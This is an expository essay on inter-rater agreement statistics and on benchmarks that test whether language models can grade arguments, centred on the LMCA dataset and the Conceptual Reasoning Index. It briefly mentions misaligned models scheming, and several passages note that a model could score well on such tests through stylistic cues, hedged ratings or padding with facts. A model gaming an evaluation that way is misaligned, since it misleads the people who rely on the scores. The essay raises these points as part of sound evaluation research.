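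Not all statisticians accept that the first pair deserves such a low score. Gwet (2014), in *Handbook of Inter-Rater Reliability*, discusses the "paradoxes" of kappa and presents an alternative called AC1, which assumes that raters guess only on difficult items. AC1 is 0.81 for the first pair and 0.70 for the second, which reverses their order under kappa. A study that reports a coefficient should therefore also report the counts used to calculate it.

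Krippendorff's alpha (α) compares disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

To find the expected disagreement, a researcher pools all the raters' labels and works out how often two labels drawn at random would differ. The first pair of readers gave 175 "ironic" labels and 25 "not ironic" labels, so two random draws would differ about 22% of the time. The readers differed 15% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.15/0.22, or about 0.32. For the second pair it is 0.70. Alpha is nearly the same as kappa in this example, but researchers can use alpha with any number of raters, when some ratings are missing, and on ordered scales, where they can count a gap between 1 and 3 as worse than a gap between 1 and 2.

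The problem with common labels also arises in *Exposía* (2026), where two instructors independently graded each student's research proposal on 36 criteria. Their raw agreement averaged 0.79, with partial credit for near misses, but alpha averaged only 0.20. For several criteria, a single grade made up more than 90% of those given. The instructors may have graded carefully, but when nearly every proposal meets a criterion, the grades provide little evidence that the instructors can tell a good proposal from a bad one.

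For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + remaining noise)

Rater variance arises when some raters are harsher than others. The formula above gives the reliability of one rater's scores. To find the reliability of an average over several raters, a researcher divides the rater variance and the noise by the number of raters, which can raise the reliability greatly. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 66 people judged how sarcastic synthetic speech sounded. The ICC was 0.15 for one listener and 0.92 for the average of all 66. The second figure means that another 66 listeners would probably produce similar averages, not that the listeners agreed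 with each other.

Readers can easily overestimate agreement if they mistake the reliability of averaged ratings for that of a single rater's. In *CLIN* (2026), five people rated short Persian literary texts, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) for their averages ranged from 0.40 for originality to 0.56 for elaboration, which can look like moderate agreement. The corresponding values for a single rater are only about 0.12 and 0.20.

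All of these coefficients also depend on which items the raters see. Suppose that essays vary in quality with a variance of 1 and that the raters add noise with a variance of 0.5. The ICC is then 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67. If the researcher keeps only the better essays, whose quality has a variance of 0.25, the ICC falls to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.5), or 0.33, even though the same raters are working just as carefully. So agreement may fall as models improve just because their answers become more alike in quality.

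### The highest score a perfect judge could get

Researchers often test a model judge by correlating its scores with those of human experts. Even a perfect judge would not reach a correlation of 1, because the experts' scores contain noise. The highest correlation it could reach is called the agreement ceiling.

To calculate the ceiling, assume that each answer has one true quality and that each expert's score is this quality plus an error. Assume also that two experts' errors are equally large on average and are unrelated to each other or to the answer's quality. The two sets of scores then have only the true quality in common, so the correlation between them equals the share of the variance in each set that comes from quality. Suppose this share is 0.72.

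A perfect judge's scores would be the true quality itself. If the variance of an expert's scores is 1, the variance of the judge's scores is 0.72, and so is the covariance between the two. To get the correlation, we divide the covariance by both standard deviations:

0.72 / (√0.72 × 1) = √0.72 ≈ 0.85

So a perfect judge would correlate with either expert at about 0.85, and a model that correlates with each of them at 0.80 is close to that ceiling. If the model's errors are also unrelated to the experts' errors, its correlation with true quality would be 0.80/0.85, or about 0.94. Each expert's correlation with true quality would be only about 0.85, so the model would be a better judge than either of them.

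That conclusion could be badly wrong if the experts share a school of thought. Suppose that both learned Edmund Wilson's account of the governess and give higher scores to essays that agree with it. Suppose also that 0.36 of the variance in their scores comes from the quality of the essays, another 0.36 from how well each essay fits Wilson's account, and 0.28 from each expert's own errors, and that these three sources are unrelated. The two experts' scores still correlate at 0.72, because both sets of scores reflect the preference for Wilson as well as the quality of the essays.

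But a judge that measured quality perfectly would now correlate with each expert at only √0.36, or 0.60. A judge that measured quality and also copied the preference for Wilson would reach 0.85. The biased judge would look much better than the perfect one, and nobody could detect the bias from the experts' scores alone.

Adding more experts from the same school would make the problem harder to see. The average of ten such experts would have a reliability of about 0.96, because their individual errors would mostly cancel. Its correlation with quality would rise only from 0.60 to 0.69, and it could not exceed 0.71 however many experts were added. To find the bias, the researcher would need experts who had learned a different account, and adding them would lower the agreement.

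The assumption that an essay has one true quality may also fail. Suppose two critics think the ghosts are real, two think the governess imagines them, and all four let this affect their marks. An essay arguing that the ghosts are real might get 5, 5, 2 and 2 out of 5. A judge that perfectly predicted the average, 3.5, would give a mark that none of the critics thinks the essay deserves.

### What the published figures show

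Spangher and colleagues collected figures on human agreement while studying how well one language model can convey a concept to another. They wanted to know whether people agree about their 1,270 criteria for judging writing, such as whether a story's world is coherent. They used a language model to search for published studies, and a second pass checked each statistic against the paper it came from. They called agreement high at 0.80 or above, moderate from 0.40 to 0.79, and low below 0.40.

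They found studies for 37 of the 65 criteria that models could not convey well, and people showed moderate or high agreement on 28 of these. They also found studies for 679 of the other 1,205 criteria, and agreement on these was high for 4%, moderate for 43% and low for 53%. But 131 of the 357 low results come from one study, and without it the share of low results would be about 45%. Most of the studies also measured something only loosely related to the criterion.

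The figures below, all from their survey, are among the closest to literary and scholarly judgement.

| What the raters judged | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a narrator is unreliable | Experts, 817 texts | κ 0.71–0.75 |
| Whether a text alludes to the Bible | 3 experts | κ about 0.54–0.76 |
| Which passage better imitates an author's style | Trained readers | κ 0.54–0.58 |
| The same question about style | Lay readers | κ 0.10–0.26 |
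| Whether a tweet is meant sarcastically | 3 readers per tweet | κ 0.36–0.39 |
| Whether a story passes tests of craft | 3 of 10 experts per story, 48 stories | κ 0.27–0.66 |
| How original a joke is | 3 comedians, 240 jokes | κ 0.19 |
| Whether a manuscript deserves publication | Peer reviewers in 48 studies | mean κ 0.17 |

Experts seem to agree more when they identify a feature of a text than when they judge how good something is. This roughly matches the difference between the evidence for a reading and the reading itself. However, the survey covers creative writing, humour, news, peer review and other practical writing, but not literary criticism, history or philosophy, so it cannot show how far scholars agree about an interpretation.

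High average agreement can also hide disputed cases. Experts may agree about most unreliable narrators because most are fairly obvious, and still disagree completely about the governess in Henry James's *The Turn of the Screw*.

Many of the low results come from a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, in which experts decided whether stories passed or failed fourteen tests. Agreement varied widely between tests. Kappa was lowest for exposition and coherence, at 0.27 each, and was 0.48 for endings and 0.66 for theme. For theme, the experts judged whether the writer had handled it well, not what it meant.

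Measured agreement about the quality of arguments depends a lot on the choice of raters. Spangher and colleagues report an alpha of at most 0.22 among seven expert raters, which they attribute to *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017). *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020) gives higher figures for the collection of arguments produced by that same work, from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality.

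These figures probably differ because they describe different groups. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024) explains that Wachsmuth and colleagues chose three experts from a pool of seven because those three had agreed with one another in a pilot. The 0.22 probably describes all seven. Spangher and colleagues also label the 0.26 as the result for the best-matched pair, so the higher figures may reflect a second round of selection. Choosing raters this way is reasonable for getting consistent labels, but the chosen raters' agreement cannot show how far experts in general agree. The other four may have had a different and defensible idea of a good argument.

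Two annotators who scored school students' essays agreed much more closely. *A School Student Essay Corpus for Analyzing Interactions of Argumentative Structure* (2024) reports alphas from 0.77 (for relevance) to 0.95 across the aspects of quality they scored. This may be partly because school essays vary more in quality than posts on a debate website. It may also be easier to agree on what a school essay should contain.

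The Consensual Assessment Technique also owes some of its good reputation to averaging. In one study using it, ten poets rated the creativity of 205 poems, and the survey lists an alpha of 0.83. The survey marks this as a figure for averaged ratings, so it is probably Cronbach's alpha rather than Krippendorff's. If so, it implies a correlation of only about 0.33 between two poets. In another study, the ratings of thirteen expert judges of students' writing correlated with one another at between 0.66 and 0.79, so individual experts can sometimes agree well. But correlation ignores differences in severity, so two judges' ratings can correlate perfectly even if one judge always gives two points less.

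### Careless raters, vague questions and real disagreement

A low agreement coefficient cannot show whether the raters were careless, understood the question differently or hold different defensible views, but researchers can run the panel in ways that help distinguish these causes.

Researchers can check for carelessness by giving each rater some of the same answers again a few weeks later, without telling them. If a critic's second set of marks differs from the first as much as it differs from a colleague's, most of the disagreement is probably noise. If the critic's two sets of marks are close but still differ from the colleague's, the disagreement is stable. The interval should not be too long, because experts change their minds.

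Researchers can also plant errors, such as a sentence that James never wrote. One study in the survey did this with a fictitious manuscript, and 68% of 203 peer reviewers failed to notice that the results did not support the manuscript's conclusions. Most of the reviewers therefore agreed and were wrong, so high agreement does not rule out carelessness.

A vague question can make careful raters look inconsistent. In an example from *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020), one annotator missed the irony in an argument and rated its effectiveness as very weak. Another considered it ironic and highly effective, and a third gave it medium scores. The first two scored its effectiveness differently because they disagreed about what the writer meant. If the researchers had asked separately whether the argument was ironic and how effective it would be if it were, they could have seen where the disagreement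 began.

If agreement rises after researchers clarify a question, the original wording probably caused some of the disagreement. But researchers can also raise agreement by removing what the experts disagree about. Critics who have to assume that the governess in *The Turn of the Screw* is hallucinating will mark essays about her more consistently, because the researchers have already settled the main issue for them.

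Real differences of interpretation should produce a different pattern of disagreement from carelessness. Careless raters will disagree about quotations and dates as well as conclusions. Browning and Goldhagen dispute the policemen's motives but agree that they took part in the killings. When experts agree on the evidence and judge consistently on repeated ratings, but still reach different conclusions, the disagreement is more likely to come from different views than from carelessness. This explanation is more plausible if each expert can explain the other's reading and say what supports it.

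Researchers often also check whether people with the same training or outlook give similar scores. This is useful, but people in such a group can agree and still be mistaken. In a study of 332 viewers of *The Colbert Report*, in which the comedian Stephen Colbert played a conservative pundit, conservatives were more likely than liberals to think that Colbert meant what he said. The two groups differed in a consistent and predictable way, but viewers who thought Colbert was sincere were mistaken, because he was joking.

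Experts' explanations can help show whether a view is defensible, but they may not describe how the experts reached their scores. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied nine experts who had scored business proposals. The researchers adjusted a small language model to predict each expert's scores, first using the expert's background and then adding the criteria the expert claimed to use. Adding the criteria made the predictions worse for seven of the nine. The method may be partly at fault, but the experts also wrote down their criteria after scoring and may have been rationalising. Panels should therefore collect reasons at the same time as scores.

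Lin and colleagues argue that disagreement between experts can reflect genuine diversity. But disagreement alone does not show that a question has no correct answer. In another study from the survey, 109 mathematicians split over whether one elementary proof was valid, even though mathematicians share methods for checking proofs.

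## Can an argument be graded when its conclusion cannot be checked?

Experts who disagree about a conclusion may still agree that a particular argument for it is bad. If they do, researchers can test whether a model can tell good arguments from bad ones on a contested question without having to settle the question.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) presents the most developed test of this kind. Each item in the dataset, now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), pairs a position text, which states or defends a view, with a critique meant to refute it. Experts rate the critique using a rubric. A model then rates the same critique, and the researchers measure how far its ratings are from the experts'.

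The dataset covers what the researchers call conceptual questions. Nobody has access to the answers or to an accepted method for finding them, but people can make progress by debating arguments. Free will is a typical example, though the researchers are mainly interested in the risks of AI. In a forum post, Cooper points out that much AI safety research is about systems more capable than any human, for which there is no obvious precedent, and that people may have to get some things right the first time. *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (williawa, 2026) argues that weak conceptual reasoning is a large part of what keeps today's somewhat misaligned models from scheming. That is an objection to the project's aim of improving such reasoning, and the measurement could be sound even if the objection is right.

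### Why a critique may be easier to judge than a theory

Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever produces the most welfare overall. Bob could reply that our moral judgements seem to depend on more than consequences, since many people would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one but would not push a man in front of it to save the same five. Or he could reply that the theory has problems when the amount of welfare at stake is infinite.

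Cooper and colleagues think people can agree about these two objections whatever they think of utilitarianism. Both are sensible if Alice has not addressed them. The trolley objection is more central but will always rely on intuition. The objection about infinity is easier to make rigorous, but it hardly matters if Alice has limited her theory to finite cases. So a rater needs to know what Alice has already written, and may find it easier to judge how central an objection is than to judge all its qualities at once.

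The paper also points out that philosophers have settled few of their large debates, while their textbooks concentrate on arguments that both sides consider important. This is rather weak evidence, because two philosophers can agree that an argument is important even if one thinks it succeeds and the other thinks it fails.

### Seven ratings for each critique

The raters score every critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions.

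| Dimension | What the rater has to judge |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true |
| Clarity | Whether a reader who makes some effort can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the argument |
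| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one objection |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

Centrality multiplied by strength gives the proportion by which the critique should reduce the confidence of someone who had found the position convincing. In the rubric's example, a writer thinks that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either would establish Z, so Z is 75% likely. Refuting X would lower this by a third, to 50%, so an attack on X alone has a centrality of about 1/3.

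Raters often score a critique's centrality and strength differently but arrive at similar products of the two. One position text recommends approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they approve of, and one critic objects that they would still have to vote strategically. Emery Cooper gave this critique 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while Lukas Finnveden gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The products are almost the same, at 0.34 and 0.32, and both raters gave the critique 0.35 overall. Because this happens often, the researchers use only the product when they score models.

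The rubric also gives rules for many hard cases. Raters must read a position fairly literally. If someone claims only that one voting system resists tactical voting better than another, the objection that it elects more extreme candidates is irrelevant. When a position is ambiguous, raters give extra weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst. They give no credit for strength to appeals to authority or to points that are "priced in", which anyone who held the position would obviously know already, such as the objection that a policy might have some unspecified downside.

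A critic who makes one correct argument among many wrong ones should generally get the same product of centrality and strength as a critic who makes only the correct one, but a lower mark for correctness. Raters start from this product and adjust it to reach the overall rating. They might raise a 0.5 to 0.6 for insight and good writing, or lower a 1 to 0.5 if a perfect refutation appears in a confused, error-filled critique.

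### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers hold that purely factual premises can never imply that somebody ought to do something. One position text offers a counterexample using characters from P. G. Wodehouse. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and the second is that everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true. It follows that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. Both premises look factual, since the first reports a belief and the second is about whether beliefs are true.

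One critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise only states Aunt Dahlia's opinion, so even a reader who thinks Bertie should stay single can accept it. Another critic finds the "ought" in the second premise, which implies that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes we ought to do something, we ought to do it. Three experts rated the first critic 0.00, 0.00 and 0.05 overall, and the second 0.95, 1.00 and 1.00.

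Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave the mistaken critique a score of 0.9. It classified the first premise as describing a belief, but still counted the "ought" inside that belief as moral content. Cooper and colleagues describe this as a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion after little reasoning.

They score such failures in two ways. The first is a weighted average of the gaps between the model's ratings and the expert's:

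error = 0.5 × overall gap + 0.2 × gap in centrality × strength + 0.1 × clarity gap + 0.1 × correctness gap + 0.05 × dead weight gap + 0.05 × single issue gap

Opus 4 and Emery Cooper agreed about the critique's centrality, clarity, dead weight and single issue. But Cooper gave it 0 for strength, correctness and overall quality, where Opus gave 0.9, 1.0 and 0.9. The error is therefore

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73

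The largest possible error is 1, and GPT-5, the best model in the paper, averaged 0.211. If the expert's clarity rating is below 0.5, the error is the average of only the clarity and overall gaps, because an expert who cannot tell what a critic means cannot reliably rate the rest.

The other score is the weighted pairwise ranking error, which compares two critiques of the same position. If the model puts them in the same order as the expert, the error is 0. If it reverses them, the error is the difference between the expert's two overall ratings, and if it ties them, the error is half that difference. If Opus had given the better critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument 0.95, its ranking error would have been 0, even though it gave the worse one 0.9. If it had given the better one 0.8, the error would have been 1.00, the difference between Cooper's ratings. GPT-5's average error was 0.080, compared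 with 0.173 for random ratings. More recently, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.050 in a small test in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*.

Each score has a weakness. The experts' overall ratings average a little over 0.3, so a model can keep the gaps between its ratings and theirs small by guessing near that number, without understanding much. In the paper, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite ranked critiques no better than chance, with a ranking error of 0.174, compared with 0.118 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Yet Flash-Lite did no worse on the weighted gaps, at 0.358 against 0.375. Ranking avoids this problem but cannot use 163 of the 442 positions, because they had only one rated critique and so nothing to compare it with.

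Mean squared error, a more common measure, would have encouraged hedged ratings. Suppose the experts rate everything 0 or 1 and a model is right 80% of the time. If the model also answers 0 or 1, its mean squared error is 0.20. If it answers 0.17 or 0.83 instead, the error falls to about 0.16, even though its ratings are still on the correct side only 80% of the time.

### Six raters and 52 critiques

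The 2025 paper describes 951 rated critiques, about half of them written by models. Emery Cooper rated 946 of them. To find out how much the ratings depended on the rater, the researchers randomly selected 52 critiques of 19 positions. Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld, Chi Nguyen and Alexander Kastner rated all 52, Lukas Gloor rated 43 and Finnveden rated 23. At first, nobody saw anybody else's ratings. The group then discussed and revised the ratings for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and spent more time doing so in writing. The instructions were to revise a rating because of an argument, not merely because others disagreed.

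The researchers used the average of the final ratings as their standard and measured distance from it with the weighted gaps. Individual raters' first ratings were on average 0.081 to 0.127 away, and their final ratings were 0.058 to 0.069 away. GPT-5's ratings were 0.169 away.

This comparison favours the humans, because each of them helped to set the standard and GPT-5 did not. On the critiques that everybody rated, the expert furthest from the standard gave first ratings that were 0.149 from it, only slightly closer than GPT-5's 0.153. A fairer comparison uses Cooper's first ratings as the standard. On the 209 critiques that she and Oesterheld both rated, Oesterheld's average error was 0.139 and GPT-5's was 0.208. Kastner and Nguyen were also closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was.

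Large disagreements usually came from different readings of the position or the critique, or from different views about how much detail a refutation needs. Some were more substantive, such as whether a line of argument was basically right. Disagreements about correctness were often trivial, because someone had estimated the proportion of true claims by eye and got it wrong.

Discussion narrowed the vast majority of the large disagreements to a gap of at most 0.3 between any two raters. That is a generous standard, since it counts ratings of 0.35 and 0.65 as close enough. Three disagreements remained large. In one, the raters understood a text differently and still found each other's interpretations implausible after discussion.

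Another critique concerned the claim that poverty does not make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. The critic compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and finds it odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Cooper gave the critique 0.35 overall, while three other raters gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. The critique is an intuition pump, an example designed to draw out an intuition, so its strength depends on how far the reader shares that intuition.

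The third was about a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critic objects that people have a right to choose where they live. The overall ratings range from 0.13 to 0.70 because the raters could not agree how far the proposer had already taken this objection into account. Somebody who proposes forced relocation presumably knows that it takes away people's choice, but may not have thought much about the value of choosing one's neighbours.

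### The larger dataset and the Conceptual Reasoning Index

By August 2026 the LMCA dataset had grown to 1,461 arguments against 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines it with two other tests. LMCA makes up 60% of the index. ACCoRD, which checks whether a model's answers are logically consistent, and DTBench make up 20% each.

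DTBench tests models on decision theory, especially problems like Newcomb's, in which you can take a closed box alone or also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Philosophers disagree about whether to take one box or both. But a question about a contested subject can still have a correct answer, for instance if it asks what a particular theory recommends. According to the research group Epoch AI, DTBench has 407 questions with correct answers, which count towards the score, and 130 about a model's attitudes, such as whether it would take one box, which don't. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the scored questions correctly, where guessing would give 40%, so the benchmark is no longer very informative about the best models.

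The LMCA part of the index uses a new score. According to Epoch AI, it is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. A model that is uniformly harsh therefore loses nothing. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the agreement ceiling for this score is about 85. They expect perfect scores to be possible on the other two tests, so the ceiling for the whole index is about

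0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. The index combines LMCA with two other tests, so this score is not the percentage of arguments the model judged correctly. A model with perfect scores on the other two tests would need only 56 on LMCA to reach 73.6. The best scores on the index had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that LMCA would start to saturate about a year after the launch.

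### Do the ratings support the thesis?

The thesis is that people agree more about arguments than about conclusions, but the rater experiment measured only agreement about arguments. Showing this would also require the raters' opinions of the conclusions. The paper describes a critique whose strength raters largely agreed on, even though some accepted its conclusion and others rejected it. That is the right sort of evidence, but it is a single case. The researchers could ask each rater beforehand how likely each position is to be true, then check whether raters give higher ratings to critiques of positions they reject.

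The dataset also depends heavily on one person, Emery Cooper, who supplied about two thirds of the ratings in both versions. More than half of the arguments in the later version have a rating from only one expert. For most items, then, a model's score reflects how closely it agrees with her. On the 52 critiques, her first ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.123, but by only 0.077 after she rechecked them alone, so many of her first ratings contained mistakes that she could find herself. Cooper and colleagues answer that other experts' ratings are much closer to hers than models' ratings are, and the 2025 paper describes plans for more second ratings and more checking.

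She also rechecked the ratings that differed most from those of the strongest models. This would catch many slips, but not mistakes she shared with the models, and it could gradually make the standard more like the models' judgements. The researchers thought rechecking had helped much more than seeing the models' ratings.

A more serious worry is that the raters come from a small intellectual circle. Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Kastner all work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and one of the position texts is a blog post by Oesterheld. The raters, including Oesterheld, could not agree on the post's main conclusion. People who talk regularly may share opinions about what needs defending, and their agreement would hide this, as it would among critics who had all learned Edmund Wilson's account of the governess.

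The Aunt Dahlia ratings may be an example. The philosopher Mark Nelson published the Aunt Dahlia argument in 1995 as a serious attempt to derive an "ought" from facts. The three raters were close to unanimous in giving full marks to the critic who found the "ought" in the second premise, but Nelson presumably would not have done so. The raters may well be right, but their agreement shows only that these three people found the reply decisive. Cooper and colleagues concede that different raters might have produced different results.

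A panel of Kant scholars or political philosophers could help by rating the same 52 critiques, but they would need access to the dataset, which the group restricts. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, the forum post announcing an early release, called the dataset "half-baked" and offered it mainly to people the group knew or could easily vet.

The researchers hid the source of each critique, except in some early ratings, but raters could often guess from the style whether a model had written it. Model-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak, while the long ones that the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong. A rater could therefore mark down prose that sounds like a model's, and a model could score well by recognising the same style. The correlation used in the index may make this easier, because it compares critiques across different positions.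 Cooper and colleagues warn that a model could do well in such "meaningless ways". A model trained on the ratings still did better than its untrained version when it judged reworded critiques, which offers some reassurance.

Raters cannot grade some critiques without taking a side. If a position depends on the existence of God and the critic only denies that God exists, the rater has to judge whether God exists. In a less obvious case, a position text argues that choosing an embryo because it will be deaf is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critic relies on the view that an act is bad only if it is worse for some particular person, and the deaf child would otherwise never have existed. Many people find this view attractive at first, but philosophers know serious objections to it. The raters tried to weigh the critique's initial appeal against these objections, but did not always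 agree on the result.

Cooper and colleagues reply that disputed conclusions and intuitions caused much less disagreement than differences of interpretation did. They also think longer position texts, which supply more of the background, would make the ratings less subjective. The first reply would be more convincing if the raters had more varied opinions, because people who mostly agree about ethics will rarely discover that their ratings depend on their ethical views.

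One person's intuitions may also be unstable. Weinberg (2026), in *Where Intuitions Conflict*, describes Joshua Knobe's argument that a thought experiment often pulls the same person in opposite directions. If so, a middling rating for an intuition pump could mean that the rater felt strongly pulled both ways, and the same rater might give a different number next month. The LMCA raters did find strength ratings between about 0.2 and 0.8 harder to decide than ratings near the ends of the scale, and they sometimes could find no concrete reason for a difference of less than 0.3.

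A supervisor with reliable ratings of how strong each objection to utilitarianism is would still have to combine the ratings, allow for the replies, and compare the result with the objections to other theories. The researchers assume that grading arguments helps people reach conclusions, and note that people usually reason this way. But a model could rate each objection well and still combine its ratings badly.

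### A rubric for readings of literature and history

Cooper and colleagues list topics including ethics, philosophy of mind and politics, but not literature or history. Scholars in those fields could still use the method. For example, the position might be that the governess in *The Turn of the Screw* imagines the ghosts. Even a critic who agrees can see that Mrs. Grose's recognition of Peter Quint is a more serious objection than the ghosts' resemblance to the apparitions in psychical research. But her recognition of Quint is a weaker objection if the position already includes Wilson's reply to it, so raters would need to know whether it does.

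Much of the LMCA rubric would carry over. Raters could judge how much of a reading depends on a particular passage, how well that passage supports the reading, and how much of the essay is padding. They would also need some criteria that the rubric lacks or treats differently.

| Criterion | For a literary reading | For a historical explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Are the quotations genuine, in context and from the right edition? | Do the sources exist, and do they contain what the writer reports? |
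| Discrimination | Does the evidence favour this reading over its main rival? | Would the evidence look different if the rival explanation were true? |
| Awkward evidence | Does the critic deal with passages that fit badly? | Does the historian deal with testimony that points the other way? |
| Fairness | Would a supporter of the rival reading accept the description of it? | Would the opposing historian accept the summary of their case? |

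Accuracy should probably be a condition for a high mark rather than one score among several. In LMCA, false claims do not usually reduce a critique's strength, which makes sense when one good objection is enough to refute a theory. An invented quotation in an essay is worse, because it gives the reader a reason to distrust every other quotation. A rubric could cap the total mark of any essay that contains an invented quotation.

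Raters would find it easier to grade an argument if the writer kept its parts separate. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes a prototype, Pensatura, that does this for philosophy. It records an argument's premises separately from the claim that they support the conclusion, so that a critic can attack either. It keeps each interpretation with its sources and rival readings, and distinguishes what an author argued from later improvements to the argument. This last distinction is important in the history of philosophy, where a scholar can easily credit Kant with a better argument than he made.

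The criterion about awkward evidence would be hard to apply to history. Any fixed rule about the policemen's excuses would favour either Goldhagen or Browning, just as an answer key would. The raters could instead ask whether the historian states a rule for testimony and applies it consistently. That would be fair to both men, but it would also give good marks to a historian who consistently applied a bad rule.

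A rubric's weights can also decide the result. In the benchmark on Chinese imperial examinations, two facts were worth more than a conclusion supported by evidence. A model trained or instructed to score well on such a rubric could do so just by supplying more facts.

The LMCA scale has a deeper limitation for literature, because it measures how much an objection should lower a reader's confidence in a position. This suits the dispute about James's ghosts, but not the two compatible readings of Karen Blixen's old woman. A critic who notices that the old woman's arrival is comic gives no reason to doubt that it also foreshadows her death, so the remark would score close to zero as an objection, though it could be the most helpful thing anyone has written about the passage. A literary rubric would therefore need a separate rating for how much a reading explains that others had missed. Raters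 would also have to drop the instruction to read literally, since a critic may make a point through irony or her choice of quotations.

Even then, an essay could meet every criterion and be dull, or answer a question nobody needed to ask. The philosophers whose changing standards Weinberg described may have noticed a quality that separate criteria leave out. Researchers could look for it by asking critics to give each essay an overall mark before they see the rubric, and then discussing the essays whose overall and rubric marks differ most.

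## Is choosing between two answers more reliable than scoring each one?

A critic who cannot decide whether an essay deserves 60 or 70 out of 100 may still be sure that it is better than another essay on the same book. In a pairwise preference test, judges make only the comparison. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone observed in 1927 that people compare two things more reliably than they score one. Comparison also removes a common source of disagreement, which is that some examiners mark more harshly than others. If one examiner gives two essays 70 and 60, and a harsher examiner gives them 50 and 40, both prefer the first essay.

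### From wins to a scale

Researchers usually turn preferences into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a strength, θ, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = e^θA / (e^θA + e^θB)

The odds that A wins are then e^(θA − θB), so they depend only on the difference between the two strengths. A computer finds the strengths that best fit the recorded wins and losses. If essay A beats essay B in 75% of comparisons (odds of 3 to 1) and B beats C in two thirds (odds of 2 to 1), the model predicts that A will beat C with odds of 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time, even if no judge has compared the two.

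Many leaderboards report these strengths on a scale borrowed from the Elo ratings of chess players. A gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, as *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) explains in an analysis of votes on a French platform for comparing models. The gap is therefore

gap = 400 × log₁₀(odds)

If a model wins 75.33% of its comparisons, its odds of winning are 0.7533/0.2467, or about 3 to 1, and its lead is about 194 points. A model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the time.

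### A poor winner and a circle

Elo ratings measure models only relative to each other. Leaderboards often set the average at 1,000, but adding 500 points to every rating would not change which model is predicted to win a comparison, or how often. A high rating therefore means that judges preferred a model's answers to its rivals' answers, though all of them may have been bad. If two essays on *The Turn of the Screw* both rely on invented quotations, the model whose essay is preferred still gains rating points.

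The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that preferences form a consistent order, and they may not if judges care about different qualities. Suppose that one essay on James's novella is best on his wording, another on its historical context, and a third has the most original thesis. Three critics rank them like this:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 1 | Wording | Context | Originality |
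| Critic 2 | Context | Originality | Wording |
| Critic 3 | Originality | Wording | Context |

Two of the three critics prefer the essay on wording to the essay on context, two prefer the essay on context to the original one, and two prefer the original one to the essay on wording, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. *Skewed Score* (2025) points out that the Bradley-Terry model cannot represent such cycles. Here it would give all three essays the same rating. Somebody who saw only the ratings would conclude that the essays were equally good, when the critics actually disagree about what makes an essay good.

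### Sixteen law professors

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) used pairwise preference to test tutoring in contract law. Sixteen professors from fourteen American law schools, all teaching from the same casebook, wrote questions of the sort that first-year students ask after class. The researchers chose 40, ten in each of four categories: recalling a case or statute, explaining a doctrine, giving the policy reasons for a rule, and applying the law to invented facts. One question in the last category asks whether the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz can still claim a promised $10,000 prize if the person who offered it shouts "I REVOKE!" through a bullhorn when the swimmers are halfway there.

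Each professor answered ten questions that colleagues had written. They were told to spend no more than three minutes on each answer and to avoid research if they could. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40 questions, and NotebookLM could consult the casebook. The professors then judged 2,918 pairs of anonymous answers, none of which included their own, and chose the answer in each pair that they would rather give to a student. They could not declare a tie, but they could flag either or both answers as likely to harm a student's learning.

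Judges preferred the models' answers to the professors' in 75.33% of comparisons, and every judge chose the models more often than not. The judges also flagged 3.53% of the models' answers as harmful, compared with 12.06% of the professors'. A preference shows only which answer a judge thought was better, not whether either was good. The flags partly fill this gap because they assess each answer on its own. But they record the judges' opinions, and nobody separately checked whether the flagged answers were wrong.

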